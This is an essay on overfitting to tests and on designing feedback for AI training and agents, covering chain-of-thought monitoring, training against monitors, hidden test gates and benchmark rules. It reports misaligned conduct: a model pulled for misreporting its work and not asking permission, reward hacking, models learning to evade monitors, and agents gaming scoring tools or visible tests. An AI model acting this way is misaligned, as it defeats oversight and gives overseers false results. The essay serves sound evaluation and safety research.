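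MacDermott acknowledges that people use validation scores to choose what to try next, but argues that in practice this causes far less overfitting than training on the score. The record of reused benchmarks supports him on overfitting that comes from sampling error. It supports him less on tests for misalignment, because a misaligned model that passes does so by exploiting a flaw in the test, and limiting the bits of feedback doesn't prevent that.

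In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The blogger Zvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and did worse at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. OpenAI hopes to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning. The next candidate will therefore share most of its origins with the rejected one, and its developers will know which tests the last one failed. That may well help them fix the faults, but a pass on the same two tests will be weaker evidence than it would be from an unrelated model.

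### When training on the test is the better choice

A reply to MacDermott's post accepts his arithmetic but disagrees that developers should always keep such tests out of training. Both terms in Bayes' rule, the odds before the test and the ratio of pass rates, depend on how developers train the model. Training on a test makes a pass less informative, but it may also produce more aligned models.

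In MacDermott's example, training on the test is worthwhile only if it raises the share of aligned models from 10 to more than 50 per cent. For that to happen, about half of the 81 misaligned models that would have failed the test would have to become aligned instead of just learning to pass. The fourth premise makes this look unlikely, but the reply argues that similar parameters aren't enough to establish that. If the rest of the training objective favours failing models by ten units, a penalty of one unit changes little. The outcome also depends on whether aligned models are close by.

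The answer also depends on how far training has progressed. A weak model early in training may be unable to game a test that a more capable model would pass easily, and its values may still be easy to change. Training on the test then could make the model more aligned, even if the test is useless by the end. For the same reason, the reply suggests that discarding failures early may work better than waiting until training is complete.

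Some tests do harm when developers train on them. Suppose a model gets a better score for confessing fewer mistakes. A mostly aligned model that makes small errors will struggle to score well because it admits them, while a misaligned model can score well by never admitting any. Misaligned models could then pass more often than aligned ones, and a developer would do better to release the first model it trains than to select one that passes.

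Cost also matters. If each run cost $10 billion, a figure from the reply, the average of 5.6 runs needed to get a pass would cost $56 billion. A company that could afford only three runs would have a 45 per cent chance of at least one pass. If a company has only one model and will release it whatever the result, it gains little by keeping the test out of training.

The reply recommends using good tests on throwaway runs to find out which training ideas fail, then using the best idea in the final run. The developers then deliberately learn from the test results. Developers who are able to do the extra runs should prefer this to random retries, but the warning about revisions that only hide a fault still applies.

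### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

The most prominent test that developers try to keep out of training is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which an automated system reads a model's written reasoning and flags suspicious behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this reasoning may contain information that training discourages a model from showing in its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective at detecting reward hacking than monitoring only actions and outputs. They also found that a weaker model, GPT-4o, could monitor a stronger one.

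On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend penalising models that try to exploit their test environments, but hiding the models' step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders. Developers can then train on behaviour and keep the reasoning as a separate check. The guidelines also call for thresholds that block a model if it recognises too often that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it advances to the next stage of development.

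The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a milder position. It recommends that, all else equal, developers prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice".

Developers can break such a rule by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses Anthropic's disclosure that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning to the reward function in about 8 per cent of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected two earlier models. One of them, Opus 4.6, also had a separate error that exposed less than 0.01 per cent of samples.

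Redwood Research suggests that inspecting 100 random examples of exactly what the reward function received could have revealed the larger error. Such a sample would almost certainly contain an exposed case at a rate of 8 per cent, but would have at most a 1 per cent chance of containing one at a rate of 0.01 per cent. An automatic check could cover more episodes by changing only the reasoning in each recorded episode and testing whether the reward changes. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic relied little on the chain of thought in its own risk report, so these errors may not reflect how carefully it handles the central parts of its safety plan.

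Hiding the reasoning from graders may also not be enough. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on outputs alone can still make the reasoning less informative. Anthropic's models write down little of their reasoning, and Redwood Research thinks an indirect effect of this kind is a more likely cause than the accidents. It guesses that the models sometimes think in their visible answers, which graders do see, and don't distinguish sharply between their reasoning and their answers.

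A test can also lose value for reasons unrelated to graders. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. Better pretraining and some architecture changes improved models' ability to work without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase their control over what they write. Both abilities are imperfect measures of how well monitoring works, but the researchers expect monitoring to get harder as models become more capable. A developer who keeps a test out of training therefore still has to check periodically that the test works.

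### Should anyone train on a monitor?

Zvi, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), takes the strictest position, that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on its reasoning or on any technique for analysing how it reached that output. Training on such a technique teaches the model to defeat it, and developers then lose their means of finding out what the model is doing. Experiments so far, including those in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), suggest that training against a monitor can reduce reward hacking but can also teach evasion, and that careful design improves the results.

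*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes an exchange between Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Bronson Schoen. Nanda argues that all training optimises some imperfect measure of good behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on a model's internal activity, and thinks the question should be settled by experiment.

Schoen replies that developers need to keep a detector they haven't trained on. If they train on a model's behaviour, they can still check its reasoning and then its internal activity. But if they train on the internal activity and see no more bad behaviour, they may only have taught the model to disguise that activity, and they have no other detector to check. He also expects companies to adopt any useful method until someone proves that it causes concealment, whereas he thinks they should first have to show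 that it doesn't.

Nanda answers that "internals" covers many techniques, and that one may still work when another fails. One such technique is the probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. If developers train against one fixed probe, they can probably train a new one afterwards for evaluation. He is more worried about retraining the probe every 100 steps during training, because the model might then learn to represent things in ways that no probe can easily read.

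Both want some check to still work after training, and they disagree mainly about how likely that is. Schoen's demand for evidence beforehand seems the safer default, since developers who lose their last working detector may have no way to notice.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours using some measures in training and holding back others that make different mistakes. It also prefers more targeted responses over simple penalties. For example, a judge that detects misbehaviour could describe it in general terms, and the developers could then train the model on a principle that rules out all misbehaviour of that kind. The post favours training against careless work and reward hacking more than against scheming, and says that developers who catch a model scheming should probably not deploy it. A commenter objects that these everyday corrections are the danger, because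 each one may remove a little of the evidence that would reveal something worse.

Dividing the measures in this way requires knowing which ones fail together, and that is hard to check. Another commenter proposes training a model against one of several methods of detecting misalignment, then measuring how much worse the others become at detecting the misbehaviour that remains.

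## What does a learner lose when feedback is narrow?

Narrow feedback slows a learner down and can hide some improvements completely. An evaluator that returns one bit keeps the learner from seeing quirks of the test that it shouldn't exploit, but also from seeing why a program failed.

### How many answers a search takes

Suppose exactly one of 1,000 equally likely strategies works. Identifying it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so a learner needs at least 10 one-bit answers. Ten are enough only if each answer rules out about half of the remaining strategies. An evaluator that tests one complete program at a time and returns "pass" or "fail" rules out only one strategy per failure, so the search takes about 500 queries on average. The first answer carries only about 0.011 bits, because it is almost certain to be "fail". If the evaluator instead named the right strategy in a comment,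 the search would end after one query.

A learner can search with fewer queries if a strategy consists of separate choices. Ten yes-or-no design decisions give 1,024 combinations. If each right decision visibly raises the score, the learner can submit a first version, change one decision at a time and settle all ten with ten more queries. If the program passes only when all ten are right, the search again takes about 500 queries.

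The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* uses 60 training runs to test a similar case, where a learner must memorise one random value between 1 and N. In theory, a learner that sees the value needs the same small number of episodes however large N is, while one that is told only "right" or "wrong" needs a number proportional to N. The post reports results that agree with this. The number of guesses needed also depends on what the one bit of feedback conveys. If the answers were "too high" and "too low", the learner could halve the range each time and would need only about log₂ N guesses.

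### Gains smaller than the step size

Suppose the database program passes 712 of 1,000 hidden tests, and the evaluator reports an improvement only for a gain of at least 1 percentage point, or ten tests. The agent makes a change that gets five more tests to pass. The evaluator reports "not improved", so the agent reverts the change. It then tries an unrelated change that gets five other tests to pass, receives the same report and reverts that change too. If the agent had kept the first change and added the second, the program would have passed 722 tests, and the evaluator would have reported "improved".

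But the agent can't tell a change that fixes five tests from one that breaks five. Suppose it has ten candidate changes, five good and five bad. With exact scores, it can try them one at a time, and after ten queries it has kept the five good ones and gained 25 tests. With coarse scores, it has to try them in pairs, and only 10 of the 45 pairs contain two good changes. If it picks pairs at random, it finds two good pairs after about eleven queries on average and gains 20 tests. It can't detect the fifth good change, which is worth only half a step. The search takes longer when good changes are rarer. If only two of the ten are good, finding that pair takes 23 queries on average.

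Some of the hidden gains are only luck, but a fixed step size doesn't separate these from the real ones. The version of the Ladder that sets its own step size would accept a change that fixes five tests and breaks none, but reject one that fixes 40 and breaks 35, even though both have a net gain of five tests.

### Feedback in words

Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* gives the example of a judge who likes a cake's shavings and ganache and wants more cherries, but writes down only "4/5". The baker then has to bake many more cakes to find out that the judge wants more cherries.

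The post describes a method that keeps the comments. Lee, Boen and Finn (2025) tested it on drawings, prompts and molecules in *Feedback Descent*. A language model proposes a new version of the best design so far, and the evaluator returns one bit for whether the new version is better and a text explaining why. The model's parameters never change, but it sees all the earlier comments, including those on versions that lost, when it writes its next proposal.

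In the molecule task, the model looks for compounds that bind to a given protein and resemble usable drugs. The score is

s = −Vina − 10 × (1 − QED),

where Vina is a docking program's estimate of the binding energy (lower means stronger binding) and QED rates drug-likeness from 0 to 1. In an example from Stanford AI Lab, one molecule has a Vina of −6.8 and a QED of 0.824, which gives a score of about 5.0. Another has −7.1 and 0.714, which gives about 4.2. The scores show only that the first is better. The text adds that the first molecule binds weakly because it lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that the second one has. A chemist would try adding that group to the first molecule.

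Lee and colleagues ran the search for six proteins and also tried it with less feedback.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full text feedback | 9.91 |
| One bit per proposal | 8.17 |
| No feedback, best of many separate attempts | 8.13 |
| Comments shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |
| REINVENT, a reinforcement learning method for molecules | 8.90 |
| Best known molecule for each protein, from a database of about 260,000 | 9.89 |

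The one-bit answers added almost nothing here, while the text added 1.74 points. According to Stanford AI Lab, the method also needed 3.8 times fewer docking runs than REINVENT on average.

The size of the gain is less certain than the table suggests. Nearly half of the 1.74 points comes from one protein, on which text feedback scored 10.6 and one-bit feedback 5.9. On another protein, the scores were 9.8 and 9.4. The results also vary a good deal by chance. On the first protein, the search did better with half of the comments shuffled (10.2) than with a quarter shuffled (9.3). The text also included computed properties of each molecule and comparisons with known active compounds, and the learner could have looked up or computed some of this information without the evaluator.

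*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses text feedback to improve the prompts of systems built from language models. The method runs a system on a few training tasks and collects its reasoning and any text the evaluator produces, such as a compiler's error message or a list of unmet requirements. A language model diagnoses the failures and rewrites one of the system's prompts. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, the method scores it on a validation set. It keeps every prompt that is the best on at least one validation task and picks the next prompt to revise from these.

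Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, which trained the model's parameters on numerical rewards. On six sets of tasks with Qwen3-8B, the average test score was 45.2 before optimisation, 48.9 after GRPO and 54.9 after GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task set and GEPA about 3,900 on average. GRPO did better only on competition mathematics, where it scored 38 and GEPA 32.

Text feedback accounts for only part of this lead. On the four task sets outside mathematics, GEPA gained 12.4 points, but only 6.1 when it always revised the prompt with the best overall score, even though it received the same kind of text. That is still more than GRPO's 2.3, but the remaining difference may not be due to text alone, because GEPA changes a prompt and GRPO changes the model's parameters. Lee and colleagues' one-bit condition better isolates the effect of the text.

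### Bits per episode in reinforcement learning

Several writers have estimated how little information reinforcement learning gets from its rewards. John Schulman made one such estimate in Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*. LoRA trains a small add-on to a model instead of all its parameters. According to the blog post *sft v rl* (2025), Schulman argues that a small add-on is enough for reinforcement learning because the rewards contain so few bits. With 10,000 mathematics problems, 32 attempts at each and one bit per attempt, the learner gets at most 320,000 bits, while even the smallest LoRA add-on for an 8-billion-parameter model has about 3 million parameters.

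That is the maximum. If the model passes only 1 per cent of the time, its results are more predictable and carry about 26,000 bits in total.

Toby Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) estimates that the shift to reinforcement learning cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. In pretraining, a model learns from every token of a text, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write 100,000 tokens before it gets a single bit of information.

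Yet reinforcement learning works well on language models, which *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes as puzzling. It probably works partly because a pretrained model needs little information to change its behaviour usefully. Ten bits can single out one of 1,000 habits the model already has, such as checking a calculation before answering. Pass/fail rewards are much worse at teaching something the model doesn't know. To learn a random ten-digit number this way, the model would first have to guess it, which takes about five billion attempts on average.

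Reinforcement learning can therefore get too little feedback to learn quickly and still get far too much for the counting bound to guarantee anything.

### Agents with a scoring tool

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, measured what agents gain from being able to check their score. In three of their tasks, a coding agent had to find and run a specialised scientific model, for example one that estimates the redshift of galaxies from images. The measure was the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved:

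G = (S − B) / (R − B).

S is the agent's score, B is the score of its language model working alone, and R is the score of the specialised model when used properly. In the RNA-folding task, B was 0 and R was 0.735, so an agent that scored 0.628 had a G of 0.85.

Some agents had a tool that scored their current answers against the correct ones, and they could use it as often as they liked. With the tool, the average G over the three tasks rose from 0.822 to 0.923 for Qwen-122B and from 0.865 to 0.889 for Step-3.7-Flash, while the cost per run rose by 40 to 46 per cent. Without it, about three quarters of the agents checked only the format of their answers, even when instructed not to submit without convincing evidence.

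An agent could also use the tool to search for the right answers. Wiedmann and colleagues flagged a run if the agent used the tool at least five times and at least half of the repeated checks came after it had edited files without rerunning the code. They flagged 4.4 per cent of runs. Excluding these runs barely changed the averages, which fell to 0.922 and 0.878, but it cut Step-3.7-Flash's already small gain from the tool by nearly half, from 0.024 to 0.013. Most of the flagged runs were in the redshift task, which had only 20 galaxies to predict, and one agent checked its score 111 times.

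The study compares exact scores with no scores, so it shows that some feedback helps but not how detailed the feedback has to be. A fourth task suggests a limit to precise scores, which did not show agents that a different approach would work better. The task consisted of astronomy questions that the language models could answer better alone than with the specialised model, yet almost all agents used the specialised model. With the tool, Qwen-122B's accuracy rose only from 71 to 73 per cent, although language models working alone reached 97 per cent.

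Information given before the work began had a larger effect than anything else Wiedmann and colleagues varied in their main experiments. In the redshift task, agents without a full recipe did worse on average than predicting the same value for every galaxy would have. With the recipe, they matched the specialised model whether they had 5 minutes or 20. A clearer specification can therefore replace some feedback without using the test.

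### Finer ratings from people

A rating from 0 to 10 can carry about 3.5 bits of information, while a thumbs-up or thumbs-down can carry only 1. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tested whether a robot learns more from the finer scale. Ninety online workers rated short clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the workers rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half used the 0–10 scale.

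The researchers showed every clip twice without telling the workers. The first group gave the same answer 76 per cent of the time. The second group gave exactly the same number only 25 per cent of the time, but came within two points 78 per cent of the time. Much of the extra detail was therefore noise.

The researchers then trained one robot controller on each person's ratings. Controllers trained on the raw numbers did slightly worse on average than those trained on "good" and "bad". The numeric ratings did better only after a filter sorted each person's ratings into a high and a low group and weighted each rating by its position within its group. Controllers trained on these filtered ratings beat those trained on "good" and "bad" by 4.2 points, on a scale from −50 to 14.

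Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025), in *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, also found that finer ratings in opinion surveys helped only with a method that could use the extra detail. They tried to predict how a large group would answer a question from the answers of a few people, using either a trained model or a simple average adjusted towards a prior estimate. With yes-or-no answers, the two methods needed almost the same number of people. With five-point answers, the trained model needed about 44 per cent fewer people than the average, and with eleven-point answers about 54 per cent fewer. To estimate how many people would answer 3 or less, for example, the average uses only whether each person did so and ignores the exact rating.

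### Which gains were checked on fresh data?

A gain from richer feedback may itself be overfitting, unless the researchers measured it on something that did not guide the learner.

| Result | Source of the feedback | Where the researchers measured the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts (Agrawal and colleagues; Lee and colleagues) | Training and validation tasks | Separate test tasks |
| Molecules (Lee and colleagues) | A docking program | The same program |
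| Code for specialised chips (Agrawal and colleagues) | The tasks themselves | The same tasks |
| Scoring tool (Wiedmann and colleagues) | The correct answers to the test | The same answers |
| Robot ratings (Yu and colleagues) | Online workers | The robot's success at the task |
| Opinion surveys (Kagrecha and colleagues) | One group of people | Another group of people |

The prompt results are the best evidence that text feedback doesn't have to cause overfitting. GEPA took its text feedback only from training tasks and used the validation tasks only for scores.

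We would learn little from repeating the molecule search with the same docking program, because the main risk is a flaw in the program. It only estimates how well a molecule binds, and a better-informed search may also be better at finding molecules whose binding the program overestimates. Laboratory tests would be needed to check whether the molecules actually bind well.

Performance on new tasks matters less for the chip code. Agrawal and colleagues deliberately let GEPA fit the tasks, and the code's average use of the chip's vector unit rose from 4 to 31 per cent. That increase is useful to someone who wants those programs to run fast, even if the prompt doesn't help with other programs.

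### Fixing a fault or choosing a strategy

With one bit of feedback, Bertran and colleagues' agents did as well as with full scores, but the molecule search did hardly better than with no feedback. The agents were choosing among whole strategies with large effects. They also had training data, so they could study their models' errors and work out the reasons for them without the evaluator. The molecule search probably had little besides the model's general knowledge of chemistry to explain a bad score.

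Detailed feedback is most valuable for repairing a known fault. Suppose the database program fails a test and any of 100 functions could be the cause. With only "pass" or "fail", the agent may have to rewrite about fifty functions before it finds the right one. A message that rows with missing values came last instead of first would point to the sorting code, but it would also reveal part of a hidden test.

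The agent can often produce that message itself. If the specification defines where missing values belong, the agent can write its own test, run it and read the full error text without querying the evaluator. It needs the evaluator for the answer only when the specification leaves this open. A learner therefore loses least from narrow feedback when the task is well specified and it can test its own work.

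Detailed feedback also makes it easier to find weaknesses. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's goal and had it search for a prompt that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics without misstating the task. It found one that mixed irrelevant trivia with the formatting instructions. On problems from a later year than those in the search, the model's accuracy fell from 76 to 10 per cent, mostly because it printed the placeholder from the instructions instead of its answer. Wahi's optimiser similarly found which terms a judge rewarded.

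## How would one design a feedback channel?

A learner can get detailed feedback on tests that aren't used to judge it, and very little on the tests that decide whether its work is good enough. For the agent that writes a database, this design requires three sets of tests.

| Set | Tests | What the agent receives | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development tests | 300 | Each request, its correct result and the full error text | Unlimited |
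| Gate | 5,500 | "Accept" or "reject" | 50 |
| Final set | 1,000 | Nothing | One, after the agent has stopped |

The development tests help the agent find faults, so they should give it full feedback. They should also include requests that combine features. Zhao and colleagues added such tests to the visible ones in some of their tasks and left the hidden tests unchanged. The gap between visible and hidden scores fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on the SQL database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others. Better development tests are useful, but they can't replace a hidden check.

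The gate selects which version to keep. In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, the agent had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search program ranked versions by their visible scores, so it ranked the compiler below a lookup table that passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. A gate that compared the two on hidden tests would have kept the compiler.

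The final set can show whether the gate's tests resemble real use, which the gate can't. Its requests come from real users, and its author had no part in writing the other tests. The agent's program is finished before anyone runs the final set, so with 1,000 tests the final score is within 4.3 points of the true pass rate with 95 per cent probability. The gate's bound, worked out below, is 5 points. If the final score is more than 9.3 points below the gate score, sampling error is an unlikely explanation, and the gate's tests probably differ systematically from real use.

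The final set keeps this value only if nobody learns from it. If the developers reuse it for ten runs and use each result to decide whether to release the program or try again, the ten decisions can carry 10 bits, and the bound rises from 4.3 to 7.3 points.

### Choosing the numbers

The developers should first decide how large an error they can tolerate. Suppose they will adopt the new database if it handles at least 90 per cent of requests. If they can tolerate an error of 5 points, they need a gate score of at least 95 per cent.

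The counting bound requires ln 2/(2ε²) hidden tests for each bit in the transcript, where ε is the tolerable gap. That is 139 tests per bit for a gap of 5 points and 385 for a gap of 3. Keeping the risk of failure to 5 per cent requires about 1,200 more tests in this design, regardless of the transcript's length.

The table applies the formula for Bertran and colleagues' one-bit ladder to three budgets. The number of bits is the logarithm of the number of possible improvement patterns.

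| Queries | Improvements | Bits | Bound with 1,000 tests | Bound with 5,500 tests | Tests for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 12 | 8.2 points | 3.5 points | 2,700 |
| 50 | 10 | 31 | 11.7 points | 5.0 points | 5,500 |
| 200 | 20 | 87 | 18.3 points | 7.8 points | 13,400 |

Doubling the number of tests therefore makes up for doubling the number of bits. Going from 31 to 62 bits would raise the number of tests needed from 5,500 to about 9,800, which is slightly less than double because some tests are needed regardless of the number of bits.

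How many hidden tests developers can produce depends on the task. For a database, they can generate random requests and get the correct results from an established database program, so 5,500 tests are easy to produce. Tests are harder to produce for contract reviews that need a human label. The largest set Wahi describes had 100 cases, 19 of them hidden, and the evaluator released only the pass rate on the hidden cases. After one round of optimisation, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the visible cases and 10.5 on the hidden ones. Wahi considers this good evidence of real improvement, but 10.5 points is only two hidden cases, and repeating an unchanged evaluation could typically move the result by one case. Developers with so few hidden tests would do better to save them for a single final check.

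A budget of fifty queries in a twelve-hour run allows one about every 14 minutes, which is plenty for an agent that can test its work locally. Keeping the gap at 5 points would take about 40 more tests for a fifty-first query, compared with about 300 for an eleventh improvement. If the agent often has promising ideas that turn out not to work, the developers should therefore give it more queries rather than more improvements.

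The step size is 2 points, or 110 tests. Suppose the agent rewrites its program completely and changes the results of 40 per cent of the tests without making the program better or worse. Chance would typically move the score by 0.85 points, so the gate would accept such a rewrite about 1 per cent of the time. The step also keeps the agent from using up its ten improvements on trivial gains. If the first submission passes at least 82 per cent of the tests, nine more steps of 2 points cover the rest of the scale, so the agent can't run out of improvements early. An agent that starts lower should combine several changes that work on the development tests before it submits.

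This calculation assumes that the same program always gets the same score. If the submission is an AI agent, its score can vary from run to run. Wiedmann and colleagues found that about 54 per cent of the variation in their agents' scores came from repeating the same configuration. The evaluator should therefore average several runs of an agent before it answers. Averaging takes more computing time but requires no extra tests, because the answer is still one bit.

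### Sharing, logs and retirement

Twenty agents working on the database in parallel should share the fifty queries and a single best score. A coordinating program can compare their versions on the development tests and submit only the most promising one. Zindi, which hosts data science competitions, similarly gives a team the same number of submissions as an individual, and lets people form a team only if their combined submissions are within the limit.

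The gate's server records the exact score of every submission and which tests it failed. A developer who reads these records and then rewrites the agent's prompt passes on information that the budget doesn't count. During the run, only the person who maintains the tests should have access to the records, and that person should not advise the agent. Wahi separates programs in a similar way. A coordinator runs the evaluations and holds all the files, while the models that diagnose failures and draft changes see only the visible cases.

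When either budget runs out, the gate stops returning results. The developers can then run the final set, or they can retire the gate and draw 5,500 new tests. They can add the retired tests to the development tests, with full details, because those tests are no longer used to judge the agent. Replacing only half the gate would require fewer new tests, but the agent would already have adapted to the other half.

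The current best program should be the first submission to the new gate. It existed before the new tests, so its score there is within 2.3 points of its true pass rate. If it scored 95 per cent on the old gate but scores 88 on the new one, the agent probably overfitted to the old gate, though the new tests could instead be harder. Drawing both sets of tests from the same generator makes a difference in difficulty unlikely.

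### How competitions do it

Kaggle's two leaderboards correspond roughly to the gate and the final set. According to Google, which owns Kaggle, a competition's host decides how many entries a team may submit each day, how many the team must choose for final evaluation, and how to split the test data into public and private parts. Competitors usually choose two entries, according to Packt, a publisher of technical books. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* says that some competitions withhold the test data altogether and provide a few sample items, which Kaggle replaces with the test data when it runs an entry.

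Unlike the gate, Kaggle's public leaderboard returns precise scores. Over thirty days, with five entries a day and scores to four decimal places, one team could receive about 2,000 bits. Guaranteeing that its public score is within 5 points of the true value would take about 277,000 test items. Kaggle doesn't need that guarantee, because the private leaderboard decides the ranking. If 1,000 teams choose two entries each before anyone sees a private score, picking the winner from these 2,000 entries adds only 11 bits. With 5,500 private items, the winner's score is within 3.2 points of its true value.

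A developer could copy this arrangement but give the agent exact gate scores and rely on the final set alone. This would probably work in an ordinary run, since Bertran and colleagues' agents did not overfit when they saw exact scores. The one-bit gate is safer for a run that may be long or whose agent may try to game the score, because the final set reveals a problem only after the agent has used up its budget.

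Other platforms use the same split with different limits:

- Hugging Face's *Understanding the leaderboard* explains that its competitions compute both scores at every submission but show only the public one until the end.
- Zindi's *Full rules, competitions terms, and submission guidelines* set a limit for each day and another for the whole competition.
- DrivenData disqualifies anyone who tries to get around its daily limit.
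- For a university course, AIcrowd's *EPFL Machine Learning Project 1* allows five entries a day and one final choice. Teams can merge if together they have used no more than one team could have used by that date.

Limits can also change during a competition. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* announces a cut in the daily limit from 50 submissions per team to 10. In the first phase, every entry ran on 50 public and 50 private neural networks. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant, marius_binner, pointed to an entry that used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. That doesn't prove that the entry treated the public networks specially, but it shows why an evaluator should record more than scores, even if it doesn't report everything it records.

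### How benchmarks do it

ARC Prize, the nonprofit foundation that publishes the ARC-AGI benchmarks, changed its rules because of the problem the three-set design addresses. In these benchmarks, a system has to work out a rule from a few examples. The first benchmark's 100 private tasks stayed the same from 2019. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) estimated in *ARC Prize 2024* that four competitions had reported about 10,000 scores on those tasks. They called this a significant risk of overfitting, though they did not measure how much had occurred. They proposed larger, separate sets for interim and final scores.

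ARC Prize made that change in 2025. The live leaderboard used a semi-private set, and the organisers scored entries on the private set once, after the competition closed. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams. Under the old arrangement, those entries would have more than doubled the number of scores reported on the private tasks. The 2026 competition on the same benchmark keeps the two sets, according to an early version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*. ARC Prize's overview of the 2026 rules says participants must also publish their solutions before they receive official private scores. This rule is meant to promote open research, but it also fixes each entry before its author can learn anything from the private tasks.

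ARC Prize's testing policy for commercial models relies more on trusting companies and renewing the benchmark than on giving coarse feedback. The foundation has to send semi-private tasks to the companies' servers, so it requires the companies to agree not to keep the data. It tells them not to expect repeated testing for use in development, and it releases a new version of the benchmark roughly once a year. Only a few trusted parties have access to the fully private set.

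ARC Prize also compares public and semi-private scores. It treats a shrinking gap between them as a possible sign that the semi-private tasks have leaked, since everyone can already see the public ones. The gap can also shrink because systems approach a perfect score on both sets, so one has to look at the scores as well as the gap. Before accepting a new submission, ARC Prize requires the two scores to agree within 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

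The 3-point limit is strict for such small sets. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) reports that a system tuned on the 120 public evaluation tasks scored 76.1 per cent on them and 72.9 per cent on the semi-private tasks, and presents this as a sign of limited overfitting. But chance typically moves a score on 120 tasks by about 4 points, so the comparison is too noisy to confirm or rule out overfitting of a few points. Systems that have not overfitted could often exceed the 3-point limit by chance, unless ARC Prize has matched the difficulty of the two sets closely enough to remove much of this variation.

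Many agent benchmarks have a final set but no gate. In Wiedmann and colleagues' main experiments, the agent submits one answer, which the evaluator then scores. Zhao and colleagues also use their hidden tests only for evaluation. This suits a researcher who wants to measure an agent, but an agent working on a real product for twelve hours would have only its own tests for checking whether a change had helped.

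### When the gate rejects correct work

With a one-bit answer, the agent can't tell a bad program from a faulty test. Suppose the specification says that rows with missing values come last, but 150 of the 5,500 hidden tests expect them first. If the agent corrects its sorting code to match the specification, it starts failing those 150 tests and its score drops by 2.7 points. The gate rejects the correction, and the agent goes back to the incorrect order.

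The software around the tests can fail too. One of the changes Wahi describes made an agent return its findings as a list instead of the expected kind of object. The findings were correct, but the scoring script crashed, which could produce a pass rate of zero. A separate format check, run on a few public requests before the gate, would prevent this. It can return the full error text without revealing anything about the hidden tests. SIGNATE's *If an error occurs during the evaluation of my submission* states that a failed submission on its platform still counts against the limit. That rule makes sense when the failure may depend on hidden data, but a failed format check needn't count.

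The developers can find many faulty tests before the run. Each of Zhao and colleagues' tasks comes with a reference program that passes all its tests. This proves that passing is possible, but not that the tests match the specification, because the reference program may contain the same mistake. Running a second program by a different author and examining every disagreement would catch more faulty tests.

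The agent needs a way to appeal against the faults that remain. It could submit a request, the result its program returns for it, and the passage in the specification that supports that result. A reviewer who doesn't know the agent's scores then checks whether any hidden test contradicts the passage. If the reviewer answers "upheld" or "dismissed", each answer can give the agent another bit of information, so five appeals would require about 700 more tests.

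Correcting the gate during the run is also a problem because the agent's appeals would then influence which tests count, and the bound assumes that they don't. It is safer to correct faulty tests when the developers next replace the gate. If a fault is serious enough to block the agent's work, they should replace the gate at once.

People should decide these appeals where the tests call for judgement. In one of Wahi's cases, an agent correctly identified an illegal 36-month term as the main violation in a contract. The language model judging the answer failed the agent for not choosing a stray semicolon instead, and a human expert disagreed with the model.

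### When all the tests share a fault

Hidden tests add little if they are too similar to the open ones. Suppose the developers generate both from the same 200 templates and change only the names of tables and columns. An agent that writes special code for each template will pass the development tests and the gate, however many tests the gate contains. Publishing retired gate tests gives the agent more examples of each template.

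The remedy is to divide the templates between the sets, so that the gate uses combinations of features that no development test contains. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) goes further and deliberately leaves some of the private set's game mechanics out of the public set. That suits a test of how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, but a database has a specification, so its hidden tests should follow Zhao and colleagues' rule and require only what the specification requires.

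A fault in the source of the expected results is harder to detect. Suppose the specification defines 1 divided by 2 as 0.5, but the established program that supplied the expected results rounds it down to 0. The agent first follows the specification and fails some development tests. It then reads the full error text, changes its program to return 0 and passes. The gate accepts the new version because the gate's expected results came from the same established program.

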